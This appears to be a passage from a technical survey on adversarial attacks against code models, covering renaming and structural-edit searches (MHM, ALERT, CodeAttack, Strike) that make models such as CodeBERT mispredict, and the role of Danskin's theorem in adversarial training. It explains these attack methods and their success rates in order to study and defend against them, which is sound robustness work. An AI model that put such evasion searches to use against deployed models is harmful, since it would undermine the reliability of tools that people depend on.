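The attack's success rate is the share of words in function names that the model predicted wrongly after the attack, measured on 2,800 Python functions whose names it had originally predicted perfectly. Random words at random sites had a success rate of 0%. With one site, choosing the site raised the success rate by about 3 points, and adding smoothing to the alternating search raised it by another 7. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from better optimization rather than from the choice of site.

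The better searches also need more computation. If each update uses one gradient, three alternating iterations take six gradients, and smoothing can multiply this by ten. Bielik and Vechev describe a method that needs less computation. It chooses sites at random but favours those where the gradient is large.

### Searching without gradients

Black-box searches propose an edit, run the model on the edited program, and use the output to decide what to try next. Each run, called a query, needs only a forward pass, so it takes less compute than calculating a gradient.

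Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known sampling method, Metropolis-Hastings renaming (MHM), in 2020. ALERT (Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes more natural names. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) targets models that write code or summaries. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines renaming with structural edits in a search called Strike.

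| Search | Candidates | Score that the search tries to lower | Mean queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 30 random names per iteration, for up to 100 iterations | Probability of the right answer | 1,614 |
| ALERT | 30 names per variable that fit the context | Probability of the right answer | 1,946 |
| CodeAttack | The 50 likeliest substitutes for each influential token | Quality of the output | 26 to 37 |
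| Strike | Rewritten blocks of code, then 30 names per identifier | Probability of the right answer, or overlap with the reference summary | 155 to 1,505 |

Du and colleagues measured the MHM and ALERT figures, which are averages over three tasks and three small models. The CodeAttack figures are for translation between Java and C#. The Strike figures are for attacks on CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, and vary by task.

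The Metropolis-Hastings rule lets a search move through the set at random while favouring harmful programs. Suppose it weights each program by the probability that the model gives to wrong answers, and that each renaming is as likely to be proposed as its reverse. The search then always accepts a renaming that raises this probability, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. If the probability is 0.3 for the current program and 0.2 for the proposal, the search accepts with probability $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$. Accepting some less harmful programs allows the search to leave a local peak, where any one renaming would lower the probability.

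ALERT gets its candidate variable names from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the code around it. A greedy search first renames one variable at a time to whichever candidate lowers the score most. A genetic search can then continue from a population of renamed programs. It combines the renamings of two programs, makes random changes, and keeps the results with the lowest scores.

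In Du and colleagues' experiments, MHM succeeded on 57.8% of programs on average and ALERT on 20.3%, although ALERT used more queries. ALERT looks for natural names in a much narrower set, so its lower success rate doesn't show that it searches badly. Comparing MHM with WIR-Random is a fairer test of search effort, because both draw random names. WIR-Random renames each variable only once, starting with the most influential, and it succeeded on 38.8% of programs with 213 queries. MHM used more than seven times as many queries to reach its higher success rate.

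CodeAttack's low query count is also hard to compare, because some of its results may fall outside any set of semantics-preserving edits. The attack masks each token to see how much the model's output changes, then replaces the most influential tokens one by one. Jha and Reddy allow substitutes with an extra or missing operator, much like a typing error, and such an edit can change what the program does.

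Strike prompts a language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. Each request produces ten versions of one block. Strike discards those that don't parse and keeps the five most similar to the original. It then evaluates combinations of them on the target model, continues from the best one, and renames identifiers greedily. The greedy stage can accept a renaming that makes the score worse, but it stops after two in a row. Besides the queries in the table, Strike makes about four or five requests to the language model for each program.

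Removing either stage makes Strike less effective. Its success rate against CodeBERT, averaged over the tasks, fell from 77.0% to 63.0% without the structural edits and to 28.9% without the renaming. Strike's highest average rate, 98.5% for vulnerability detection, is partly due to weak target models. The three models classified only about 64% of the unedited functions correctly, and many of those correct answers were probably right by a narrow margin.

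### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Every search returns some program $\hat z$, and if this program belongs to the perturbation set, its loss can't exceed the maximum over the set:

$$L(\theta, \hat z, y) \;\le\; \max_{z \in U(x)} L(\theta, z, y)$$

The highest loss a search finds is a lower bound on the robust loss. If a search finds a loss of 2, the robust loss is at least 2, but a low result may only reflect a weak search. Similarly, a failed attack on a program in the test set doesn't show that the program is safe. Running several searches and taking the highest loss tightens the bound, but the result is still a lower bound.

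Duan and colleagues give an example from clone detection. Four earlier attacks failed on one program after 674 to 2,783 queries each, but Strike fooled the model after 152 by inserting a few lines of dead code. An evaluation with only the earlier attacks would have counted the model as robust on this program. Strike had a larger set of edits to choose from, but a better search can also raise the measured loss within the same set. Srikant and colleagues attacked one model with both an older search and their smoothed search, and it looked much more fragile under the smoothed one.

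The gap matters during training because a quick search may miss programs that a slower attack will find. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier with a fast version of their search, which computed the gradient once and applied all the best swaps together. At test time, the full beam search succeeded against this adversarially trained classifier in 69.3% of cases, down from 98.2% for an ordinary one. They attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the difference between the two searches.

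Bielik and Vechev search randomly, trying 20 sets of edits per example in training and 1,300 in evaluation. If one candidate in a thousand fools the model, an evaluation with 20 independent draws has about a 2% chance of finding one, compared with about 73% for 1,300 draws.

An upper bound on the loss requires a different kind of method. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes a range that contains every possible value at each layer of the network, which gives a loss that no allowed edit can exceed. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the final bound can be too loose to be useful. Bielik and Vechev wrote in 2020 that applying such techniques precisely to networks of realistic size was still an open problem.

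### When the search can try everything

Trying every candidate gives the exact robust loss. For the k-adversary with $k=1$ and fixed sites, this means evaluating at most 105,001 programs. At a thousand evaluations per second, one function would take less than two minutes. The 150,000 training functions in each of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' datasets would take about six months, during which the weights could not change. Exhaustive search is feasible for checking a few programs after training, but too slow for the inner search during training.

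Bielik and Vechev make enumeration feasible in some cases by reducing the model's input. Their models represent a program as a graph, and training removes the connections that a prediction does not need. To predict that `parseInt` returns a number, for example, the model may need only the function's name and the fact that it takes two arguments. Renaming a variable elsewhere in the program then leaves the model's input unchanged.

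The reduced representation maps a huge set of programs to a small set of distinct inputs. If one variable with 10,000 possible names still affects the prediction, checking every renaming takes 10,000 evaluations. If no variable name affects it, one evaluation is enough. Bielik and Vechev note that the reduced representation is sometimes small enough to enumerate all valid modifications and check the model on each, though they expect this to work only for a subset of predictions. The result is exact for the enumerated modifications but doesn't cover any others.

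### High loss and wrong answers

The search usually maximizes cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. An attacker, however, usually wants the model to give a wrong answer. With three or more possible answers, even a perfect search may miss a program that causes one, because the model may still answer correctly on the program with the highest cross-entropy.

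Suppose two edited programs give these probabilities:

| | Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| Program B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

A search for the highest cross-entropy returns program A, which the model still gets right. Program B has a lower loss, but the model gets it wrong.

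*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the adversary should maximize the margin instead. The margin is the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the right answer, where the scores are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. In the table, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the larger wrong probability to the right one. A positive margin means an error. If any member of the set has a positive margin, the member with the largest margin does too, so a search that finds the largest margin will find an error whenever the set contains one.

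Cevher's slides on this work, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, explain why cross-entropy suits the trainer but not the adversary. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When the trainer pushes this bound down, it forces the error down too, but the adversary can raise the bound without raising the error, as program A shows.

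Their method, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs one search for each wrong answer and tries to raise that answer's score above the right one's. It keeps the input with the largest margin and updates the weights using the ordinary cross-entropy on that input. The adversary and the trainer therefore optimize different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the method and notes that the choice among wrong answers still makes the problem non-smooth.

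For code, the benefit depends on the task. A vulnerability detector has only two answers, so cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin does, and the same programs maximize both. A model that predicts function names may choose each word from a vocabulary of 5,000, and a separate search for every wrong word would be far too slow. Robey and colleagues developed the method for images, where a dataset such as CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes to search for each image.

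Black-box attacks also usually stop at the first wrong answer rather than search for the program that maximizes the loss. Strike, for instance, returns the first program that fools the model, even if others in the set have a much higher loss. For summarization, it doesn't use the training loss, and counts an attack as successful when the new summary shares no four-word sequence with the reference. The resulting program exposes a weakness, but its loss may be far below the maximum.

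Danskin's theorem applies when the chosen program maximizes the same function that training then differentiates. If training updates the weights using cross-entropy, the theorem doesn't cover a program chosen for its margin, or for being the first to fool the model, unless that program also maximizes the cross-entropy.

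## What Danskin's theorem says and when its common corollary fails

Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which adversarial training may treat the worst-case input as fixed when it computes the gradient. John Danskin published it in 1966, in work on problems such as weapons allocation, where one side chooses a plan and an opponent then chooses the most damaging response.

Danskin's theorem is correct, but a well-known corollary of it is false. According to the corollary, a small step against the gradient at any one worst-case input lowers the robust loss. This can fail even when the adversary can vary an image continuously and always finds an exact maximizer. Finite sets of programs and inexact searches raise further questions.

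### The premises

For a single training example, write the loss as $L(\theta,z)$, leaving out the fixed answer $y$, and write $U$ for the perturbation set. The robust loss is $\phi(\theta)=\max_{z\in U}L(\theta,z)$. The theorem has four premises:

1. The set $U$ is compact. For images, this means that the pixel values are bounded and the set includes its own boundary. The images that differ from the original by at most ε per pixel form a compact set. With "less than ε" instead, the loss could keep rising toward the limit without ever reaching a highest value.
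2. The loss is continuous in the weights and the input together, so a small change in both changes the loss only slightly.
3. For every fixed input, the loss is differentiable in the weights, so its graph has no kinks.
4. The gradient with respect to the weights is continuous in the weights and the input together.

The theorem does not require convexity, and the maximizer need not be unique or move smoothly as the weights change.

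The continuity of the gradient may look like a technicality, but the theorem fails without it. Let $z$ range from 0 to 1 and let

$$L(\theta,z)=\frac{2\theta^2 z}{\theta^2+z^2}$$

with $L(0,0)=0$. This loss meets the other three premises. At $\theta=0$, both the loss and its slope are 0 for every $z$, so one would expect the robust loss to be flat there. But for $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the worst choice is $z=|\theta|$, which gives a loss of $|\theta|$. The robust loss therefore rises at rate 1 on both sides of 0. The slope of $L$ equals 1 wherever $z=\theta>0$, however close both are to 0, and then drops to 0 at the point itself.

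### The formula and its proof

The theorem gives the rate at which the robust loss changes when the weights move in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\to 0^+}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}$$

This directional derivative is one-sided because $t$ approaches 0 only from above. If $U^*(\theta)$ is the set of maximizers at the current weights, the theorem states that the limit exists for every $h$ and equals

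$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{z\in U^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)$$

When the parameters move in a given direction, the robust loss changes at the same rate as the fastest-rising loss among the inputs that are currently worst. If two inputs tie for worst, and a direction lowers the loss on one at rate 3 but raises it on the other at rate 1, the robust loss rises at rate 1.

The proof compares the old and new weights in two ways. For a lower bound, take any maximizer $z$ at the old weights. The adversary can still choose $z$ at the new weights, so the robust loss there is at least $L(\theta+th,z)$. Subtracting $\phi(\theta)=L(\theta,z)$ and dividing by $t$ gives

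$$\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}\;\ge\;\frac{L(\theta+th,z)-L(\theta,z)}{t}$$

As $t$ shrinks, the right side approaches $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)$. This holds for every maximizer, including the one with the largest inner product.

For an upper bound, let $z_t$ be a maximizer at the new weights. Its loss at the old weights was at most $\phi(\theta)$, so

$$\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}\;\le\;\frac{L(\theta+th,z_t)-L(\theta,z_t)}{t}=h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta+sh,z_t)$$

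for some $s$ between 0 and $t$, by the mean value theorem. Because $U$ is compact, some sequence of these $z_t$ converges to a point $\bar z$ in $U$ as $t$ shrinks. Continuity of the loss makes $\bar z$ a maximizer at the old weights. Continuity of the gradient makes the right side approach $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\bar z)$, which can't exceed the largest inner product over the maximizers. The two bounds therefore agree.

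### Why training can hold the worst case fixed

If there is only one maximizer $z^*$, the formula reduces to $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z^*)$ for every direction. The robust loss then has an ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z^*)$$

Adversarial training computes exactly this gradient when it finds the worst input and then holds it fixed while differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient needs no term for how the worst input changes with the parameters.

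An example with one weight and one adversarial number shows why the derivative of the robust loss can be computed with the worst-case input held fixed. Let $L(\theta,z)=\theta z-z^2/2$, with $z$ between −1 and 1. At $\theta=0.5$ the worst choice is $z=0.5$, and the robust loss is 0.125. If the weight rises to 0.6 while $z$ stays at 0.5, the loss becomes 0.175. The worst choice is now $z=0.6$, which gives 0.18, so holding $z$ fixed misses 0.005 of the change. If the weight rises by only 0.01, it misses 0.00005. Making the step ten times smaller makes the missed part a hundred times smaller, so the missed part contributes nothing to the derivative.

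The chain rule gives the same result when the maximizer moves smoothly:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}$$

If the maximizer is a peak inside the interval, $\partial L/\partial z$ is zero there. If the loss is still rising at the edge of the interval, the maximizer stays at the edge after a small change in the weight, so $dz^*/d\theta$ is zero. The last term is zero in both cases. Danskin's proof does not use the chain rule, so it also covers maximizers that jump.

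Economists use a similar result called the envelope theorem. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) adapts a version by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal to networks that learn to generate images by competing against a second network. The paper notes that Danskin's premises do not guarantee that a gradient exists, so in general the theorem gives only directional derivatives.

Papers on adversarial training often omit this restriction. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, states the theorem as an equality between the gradient of a maximum and the gradient of the objective at the optimum. It cautions that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact searches, but its formula also assumes that ties between maximizers do not affect the result.

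### What convexity adds

Some versions of the theorem require the loss to be convex in the weights, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The formula for the directional derivative doesn't need this. Convexity provides a different conclusion, about subgradients. A vector $g$ is a subgradient of $\phi$ at $\theta$ if

$$\phi(\theta')\ge\phi(\theta)+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

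for all other weights $\theta'$. If the loss is convex, the gradient at any maximizer $z$ is a subgradient, because

$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\;L(\theta',z)\;\ge\;L(\theta,z)+\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

The left inequality holds because $\phi$ is a maximum, and the right one because $L$ is convex. The full set of subgradients, called the subdifferential, consists of the gradients at the maximizers and all their weighted averages. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses this version to analyse a model of Gaussian data. The loss is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the paper first rewrites the model's parameters.

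A step against a subgradient can raise $\phi$, but it still makes progress in another sense. If $\theta^\circ$ is the best set of weights, then

$$\|\theta-\eta g-\theta^\circ\|^2=\|\theta-\theta^\circ\|^2-2\eta\,g\cdot(\theta-\theta^\circ)+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

Because $g$ is a subgradient, $g\cdot(\theta-\theta^\circ)$ is at least $\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^\circ)$, which is positive until training reaches the optimum. A short enough step therefore brings the weights closer to $\theta^\circ$, even if the loss temporarily rises. This argument for using a single maximizer requires the loss to be convex in the weights, and a neural network's loss generally is not, as Cevher (2023) points out in *Mathematics of Data*.

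### The corollary and a counterexample

Mądry and colleagues derive a stronger corollary from the theorem. They claim that if $z$ is any maximizer and $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)$ is not zero, then $-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)$ is a descent direction for the robust loss. If this were true, a perfect inner search would guarantee that every sufficiently small update on an example lowers its robust loss, whichever maximizer the search returned.

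Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. Cevher, a co-author of that paper, gives a simple counterexample in his lectures. There is one weight $\theta$, and the adversary chooses a number $\delta$ between −1 and 1:

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\theta\delta=|\theta|$$

This example meets all four premises. At $\theta=0$ the loss is 0 for every $\delta$, so every $\delta$ is a maximizer. If the search returns $\delta=1$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 1, and according to the corollary, moving $\theta$ in the direction $-1$ should reduce the robust loss. But after a step of length $\eta$, $\theta=-\eta$, the adversary switches to $\delta=-1$, and the robust loss has risen from 0 to $\eta$. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but doesn't prevent it. Danskin's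 formula correctly gives the robust loss's rate of change in this direction as 1, the largest value of $-1\cdot\delta$ over all the maximizers.

One might object that $\theta=0$ is already the minimum of $|\theta|$, so no step could have lowered the loss. But the corollary also fails where improvement is possible. With two weights, let

$$L(\theta,\delta)=3+2\delta\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad \phi(\theta)=3+2|\theta_1|+\theta_2$$

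When both weights are 0, every $\delta$ is again a maximizer and the robust loss is 3. If the search returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is $(2,1)$. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to $(-0.2,-0.1)$ and raises the robust loss to 3.3. Lowering only the second weight to −0.1 would have reduced the robust loss to 2.9.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Let $g$ be the gradient at the chosen maximizer. Mądry and colleagues apply Danskin's formula to the direction $h=g$ and obtain

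$$\phi'(\theta;g)=\max_{z\in U^*(\theta)}g\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)\ge g\cdot g=\|g\|^2>0$$

This is correct and shows that the robust loss rises along $g$. They then conclude that it falls along $-g$. For a differentiable function, reversing the direction reverses the sign of the change, but at a kink it may not. For example, $|\theta|$ rises in both directions from 0.

Putting $-g$ into the formula directly gives

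$$\phi'(\theta;-g)=\max_{z\in U^*(\theta)}\big(-g\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)\big)\ge-\|g\|^2$$

The chosen maximizer now gives only a negative lower bound on the directional derivative, which may itself be positive. The derivative is negative exactly when $g$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximizer. In the two-weight example, the gradients at $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ are $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. Their inner product is −3, so a small step against either gradient lowers the loss at that gradient's $\delta$ but raises it at the other.

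The same argument works for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attackers who alter both a model's input and its weights, applies Danskin's theorem to the lowest loss over a set of inputs. The formula then takes the smallest inner product over the minimizers, so the directional derivative along $-g$ is at most $-\|g\|^2$. Lowering the loss on one minimizer is enough to lower the minimum, whereas a maximum falls only if the loss falls on every maximizer.

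### How much ties matter for images

With exact maximizers, ties can break the corollary only on a set of weights with zero volume. In the two-weight example, that set is the line $\theta_1=0$. Danskin's theorem also shows that the robust loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded near any point, and Rademacher's theorem says that such functions are differentiable at almost every point. Where the robust loss is differentiable, the gradients at all the maximizers must be equal. To see this, let $g$ be the gradient at one of them. Danskin's formula gives $h\cdot g\le h\cdot\nabla\phi(\theta)$ for every direction $h$, and applying it to $-h$ gives the opposite inequality, so $g=\nabla\phi(\theta)$.

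Training still has trouble near such a tie, because its steps have a finite length. At $(0.01,0)$ in the same example, $\delta=1$ is the only maximizer and the robust loss is 3.02. The negative gradient is a descent direction here, but a step with learning rate 0.1 raises the loss to 3.28. The step lowers the loss only if the learning rate is below about 0.013. Adversarial training also tends to create near-ties, because lowering the worst loss brings it closer to the next-worst.

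Image classifiers seem to have many near-ties. The separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found by restarting PGD had nearly equal losses. The directions from the original image to different peaks were almost at right angles, and the loss dipped along the line between two peaks, so the peaks were distinct. In Cevher's slides on *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, searches from different starting points also ended at clearly different perturbations, whose losses clustered around a value far above the loss on the unedited image. He concludes that optimized perturbations are "typically not unique".

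This is good evidence that there are several near-maximizers, but not that any are exactly tied, since PGD can't certify that it has found the highest loss. It also doesn't show that single-maximizer updates often fail. An update fails only if the weight gradients at different maximizers conflict, and the distances between images don't measure that. Two perturbations of a dog photograph may look very different and still give the same weight gradient.

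### What ReLU does to the differentiability premise

Many image networks violate the premise that the loss is differentiable in the weights. They use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the loss can have a kink when a unit's input is exactly 0. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can also cause a kink when two values tie for largest.

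Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training will never encounter them. The argument is persuasive for ordinary training, where the input does not depend on the weights. In adversarial training, the search may pick an input that lies exactly on a kink. For example, let $\delta$ range from −1 to 1 and let

$$L(\theta,\delta)=\delta-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-\theta)$$

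The loss rises with $\delta$ until $\delta=\theta$ and then falls, so for every weight between −1 and 1 the worst choice is $\delta=\theta$, which is on the kink. The robust loss equals $\theta$ and has slope 1. But if $\delta$ is fixed at this value, the slope in $\theta$ is 2 on one side of the kink and 0 on the other. Common software libraries set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so they return a gradient of 0. Training would stop, although lowering $\theta$ would lower the robust loss.

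Something similar can happen in real networks. The kinks of a ReLU classifier divide the allowed images into regions, and within each region the network's scores are linear in the pixels. Cross-entropy is then convex in the pixels, so its highest value in the region occurs at a corner. At least one worst-case image therefore either has every pixel at its limit or lies on a kink. PGD takes steps of finite length and will usually stop near a kink rather than exactly on it. In the example, it would get a slope of 0 or 2, depending on which side of the kink it stopped.

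*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that networks with kinks need a more general version of the theorem. This version covers losses that are locally Lipschitz but not differentiable, and still requires at least one exact maximizer. At a kink, versions like this replace the gradient with a set of slopes obtained from nearby points. In the example, this set runs from 0 to 2 and contains the true slope of 1, but the software may return a different slope from the set.

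Smooth activation functions avoid the problem, and many language models use them. CodeBERT, for example, uses GELU, which resembles ReLU with a rounded corner. The objection therefore applies more to image classifiers than to code models like CodeBERT.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose to replace the gradient at one maximizer with a direction that lowers the loss on several at once. They call the method Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe its steps for a single update:

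1. Run the inner search from $M$ different starting points to get $M$ adversarial inputs.
2. Compute the weight gradient at each one, $g_1,\dots,g_M$.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length, using weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.
4. Divide this average by its length and step in the opposite direction.

Let $p$ be the shortest average. Geometrically, it is the point closest to the origin among all the weighted averages. Every gradient must lie on or beyond the plane that passes through $p$ at a right angle to it, since otherwise mixing in some of that gradient would give a shorter average. It follows that

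$$p\cdot g_m\ge\|p\|^2\quad\text{for every } m$$

so a small step along $-p$ lowers the loss on all $M$ inputs, provided $p$ is not zero.

In the two-weight example, the shortest weighted average of the gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ is $(0,1)$. DDi therefore lowers only the second weight, which reduces the robust loss. In the example with $|\theta|$, the gradients 1 and −1 average to 0, which correctly indicates that no descent direction exists.

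DDi depends on finding maximizers whose gradients conflict. If the two searches return $\delta=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the gradients are $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and their shortest weighted average is $(1,1)$. A step in the opposite direction still raises the robust loss, because neither search found $\delta=-1$. DDi also needs $M$ searches and $M$ weight gradients for each update, while ordinary adversarial training needs one of each.

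On CIFAR-10, *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and that training was more stable with DDi. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using their average and spread over the current batch. PGD training of networks with both ReLU and batch normalization still performed better, and the researchers acknowledge that current theory can't explain this.

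The theory does not cover several parts of the usual training setup. With ReLU, the loss is not guaranteed to have a gradient at every point. With batch normalization, the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch, so the adversary can no longer maximize the loss on each image separately. Momentum mixes earlier gradients into each step, so training does not follow the computed descent direction, even when that direction is correct.

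On text, DDi at first appeared to make a model far more robust. Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ran the inner search on embeddings because searching over words was too slow. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each model still classified correctly under four attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters, and the other three replace words.

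| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | DDi | DDi after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 31.8 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 19.9 | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 26.7 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 26.1 | 66.7 | 22.9 |

The DDi model was almost always nearly 100% confident, so most edits barely changed its probabilities and the attacks had little to guide them. To correct for this, the researchers divided the model's scores by a constant, which made its confidence more realistic without changing which answer scored highest. They ran the attacks on the rescaled model and tested the resulting texts on the original. Most of the apparent gain disappeared, and DDi did worse than ordinary PGD training under all four attacks.

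The overconfidence came from the last step of DDi, which divides by the length of the average gradient. Without this division, the model's average confidence on unedited reviews fell from 99.97% to 96.98%, about the same as with ordinary training. Adding the division to ordinary training similarly made the model look more robust than it was. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 47.2%, then fell to 18.8% after rescaling.

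Cevher remarks in his lectures that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice. The two-weight example suggests that one reason may be that later updates can undo an increase in the robust loss. The update with $\delta=1$ moved the weights to $(-0.2,-0.1)$ and raised the robust loss from 3 to 3.3. There, $\delta=-1$ was the only maximizer, with gradient $(-2,1)$, so the next update moved the weights to $(0,-0.2)$ and lowered the robust loss to 2.8. Two DDi steps with the same learning rate end at the same point. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, which is compatible with many individual updates raising the robust loss on some images.

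## Whether the theorem holds for a finite set of programs

Danskin's theorem holds for a finite set of programs, and it needs fewer premises there than it does for images. The theorem concerns small changes in the weights, which vary as continuously in a code model as in an image classifier. It requires no derivative with respect to the input, so it still applies even though no small change leads from a variable named `i` to one named `index`. Discreteness causes difficulty earlier, by making the worst program hard to find in the inner search.

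Stored images are also discrete, since each brightness value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers treat these values as continuous for convenience. *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning* (März, 2023), for example, replaces the 256 values with the interval from 0 to 1. If discreteness alone ruled out the theorem, it would rule it out for stored images too.

### The premises one at a time

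The following check is an original derivation from the theorem's premises, not a published result about code models. It assumes that the perturbation set contains finitely many programs.

Danskin's theorem requires the set to be compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member. Every finite set is compact because an infinite sequence drawn from it repeats at least one program infinitely often, and those repetitions form a convergent subsequence. The version of the theorem in Mądry and colleagues' appendix allows any nonempty compact topological space, not just sets of images, so it applies to a finite set of programs.

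Danskin's theorem requires the loss and its weight gradient to be continuous in the weights and the input together. In a finite set, each program is an isolated point, so continuity in the input is automatic. The loss and its gradient therefore only need to be continuous in the weights for each program.

The loss must also be differentiable in the weights, which depends on the network rather than on the kind of input. A model with a smooth activation function, such as CodeBERT, meets this condition. With ReLU, the loss on a fixed program can have kinks, but only on a set of weights with zero volume. The union of finitely many such sets also has zero volume, so the loss on every program in the finite set is differentiable at almost every setting of the weights.

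Unlike a search over pixels, a search over a finite list of programs can't move the input onto a kink. Mądry and colleagues' assumption that training never encounters the kinks is therefore better founded for code than for the images they studied.

In the finite case the theorem also has a very short proof. Suppose three programs have losses of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7. If the weights move a short enough distance, the program at 0.7 can't catch up, so only the two tied programs matter. When the weights move by $t$ in direction $h$, the loss on each tied program changes by

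$$t\,h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z)$$

plus an error that shrinks faster than $t$. The maximum of the two therefore changes at the larger of the two rates, which is Danskin's formula. This proof only needs every loss to be differentiable at the current weights.

März also objects that, for image classifiers, cross-entropy becomes infinite if the right answer gets a probability of 0, and then no maximizer exists. But the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities never outputs exactly 0 for finite scores, so this can happen only through rounding.

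The network's normalization and dropout matter more in practice. Models like CodeBERT use layer normalization, which rescales values within a single example and so avoids the problem with batch normalization. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. If the search and the weight update switch off different parts, the program that maximizes the loss in the search may not maximize it in the update. Switching off the same parts in both steps, or turning dropout off in both, avoids this mismatch.

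### When the set is infinite

If dead code can be inserted without limit, the perturbation set is infinite. It is also not compact, because a sequence of programs with 1, 2, 3 and so on inserted statements has no subsequence that converges to a program in the set. There may therefore be no program with the highest loss.

The formula can fail even when a worst program always exists. To see this, take a model with one weight and let the program with $k$ inserted statements have the loss

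$$L(\theta,k)=\frac{2k\theta^2}{1+k^2\theta^2}$$

This is an original adaptation of the earlier example with a discontinuous gradient. At $\theta=0$, every program has a loss of 0 and a slope of 0, so the formula gives a slope of 0 for the robust loss. But the program with 100 statements has a loss of 0.01 at $\theta=0.01$, and the program with 1,000 statements has a loss of 0.001 at $\theta=0.001$. These are the highest losses at those weights, so the robust loss rises at a rate of 1.

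Limiting the adversary to 1,000 statements makes the set finite and the formula correct. The robust loss is then at most $2{,}000\,\theta^2$, which is flat at 0, but the loss stays nearly flat only while $\theta$ is well below 0.001. The theorem applies to sufficiently small steps, and a larger set may require much smaller ones.

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) faces the same problem with images. Its adversary chooses a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single worst image, and the set of allowed distributions may not be compact. The paper derives a formula for the directional derivative under additional assumptions. For code, the model's input length limit is usually a simpler remedy, because it leaves finitely many different inputs and the theorem applies to those.

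### Images, text and code compared

Word-substitution attacks on text also have a finite perturbation set. A 20-word sentence with ten options for each word has $10^{20}$ versions. The table compares this case with images and code.

| | Images | Word substitution in text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Every image within ε of the original at each pixel | One word per position, each from a fixed list | Every program that the permitted edits can produce |
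| Compactness | Holds | Holds, because the set is finite | Holds if the set is finite |
| Continuity in the input | Holds for standard networks | Automatic | Automatic |
| Differentiability in the weights | With ReLU, can fail at the worst image | Holds at almost all weights | Holds at almost all weights |
| Quality of the search | PGD finds many peaks of similar height but can't certify the highest | Greedy swaps can miss combinations of words | Gradient estimates and sampling can miss the worst program; trying everything works only for small sets |
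| Ties | Many near-ties; no proof of exact ties | Near-ties plausible, for example between synonyms | Near-ties plausible; exact ties when two programs give the model the same input |

The entries on ties for text and code are inferred rather than measured. Text and code satisfy the theorem's premises at least as well as images do. Their disadvantage is that the search for the worst case can't increase the loss in small steps, as PGD does for images.

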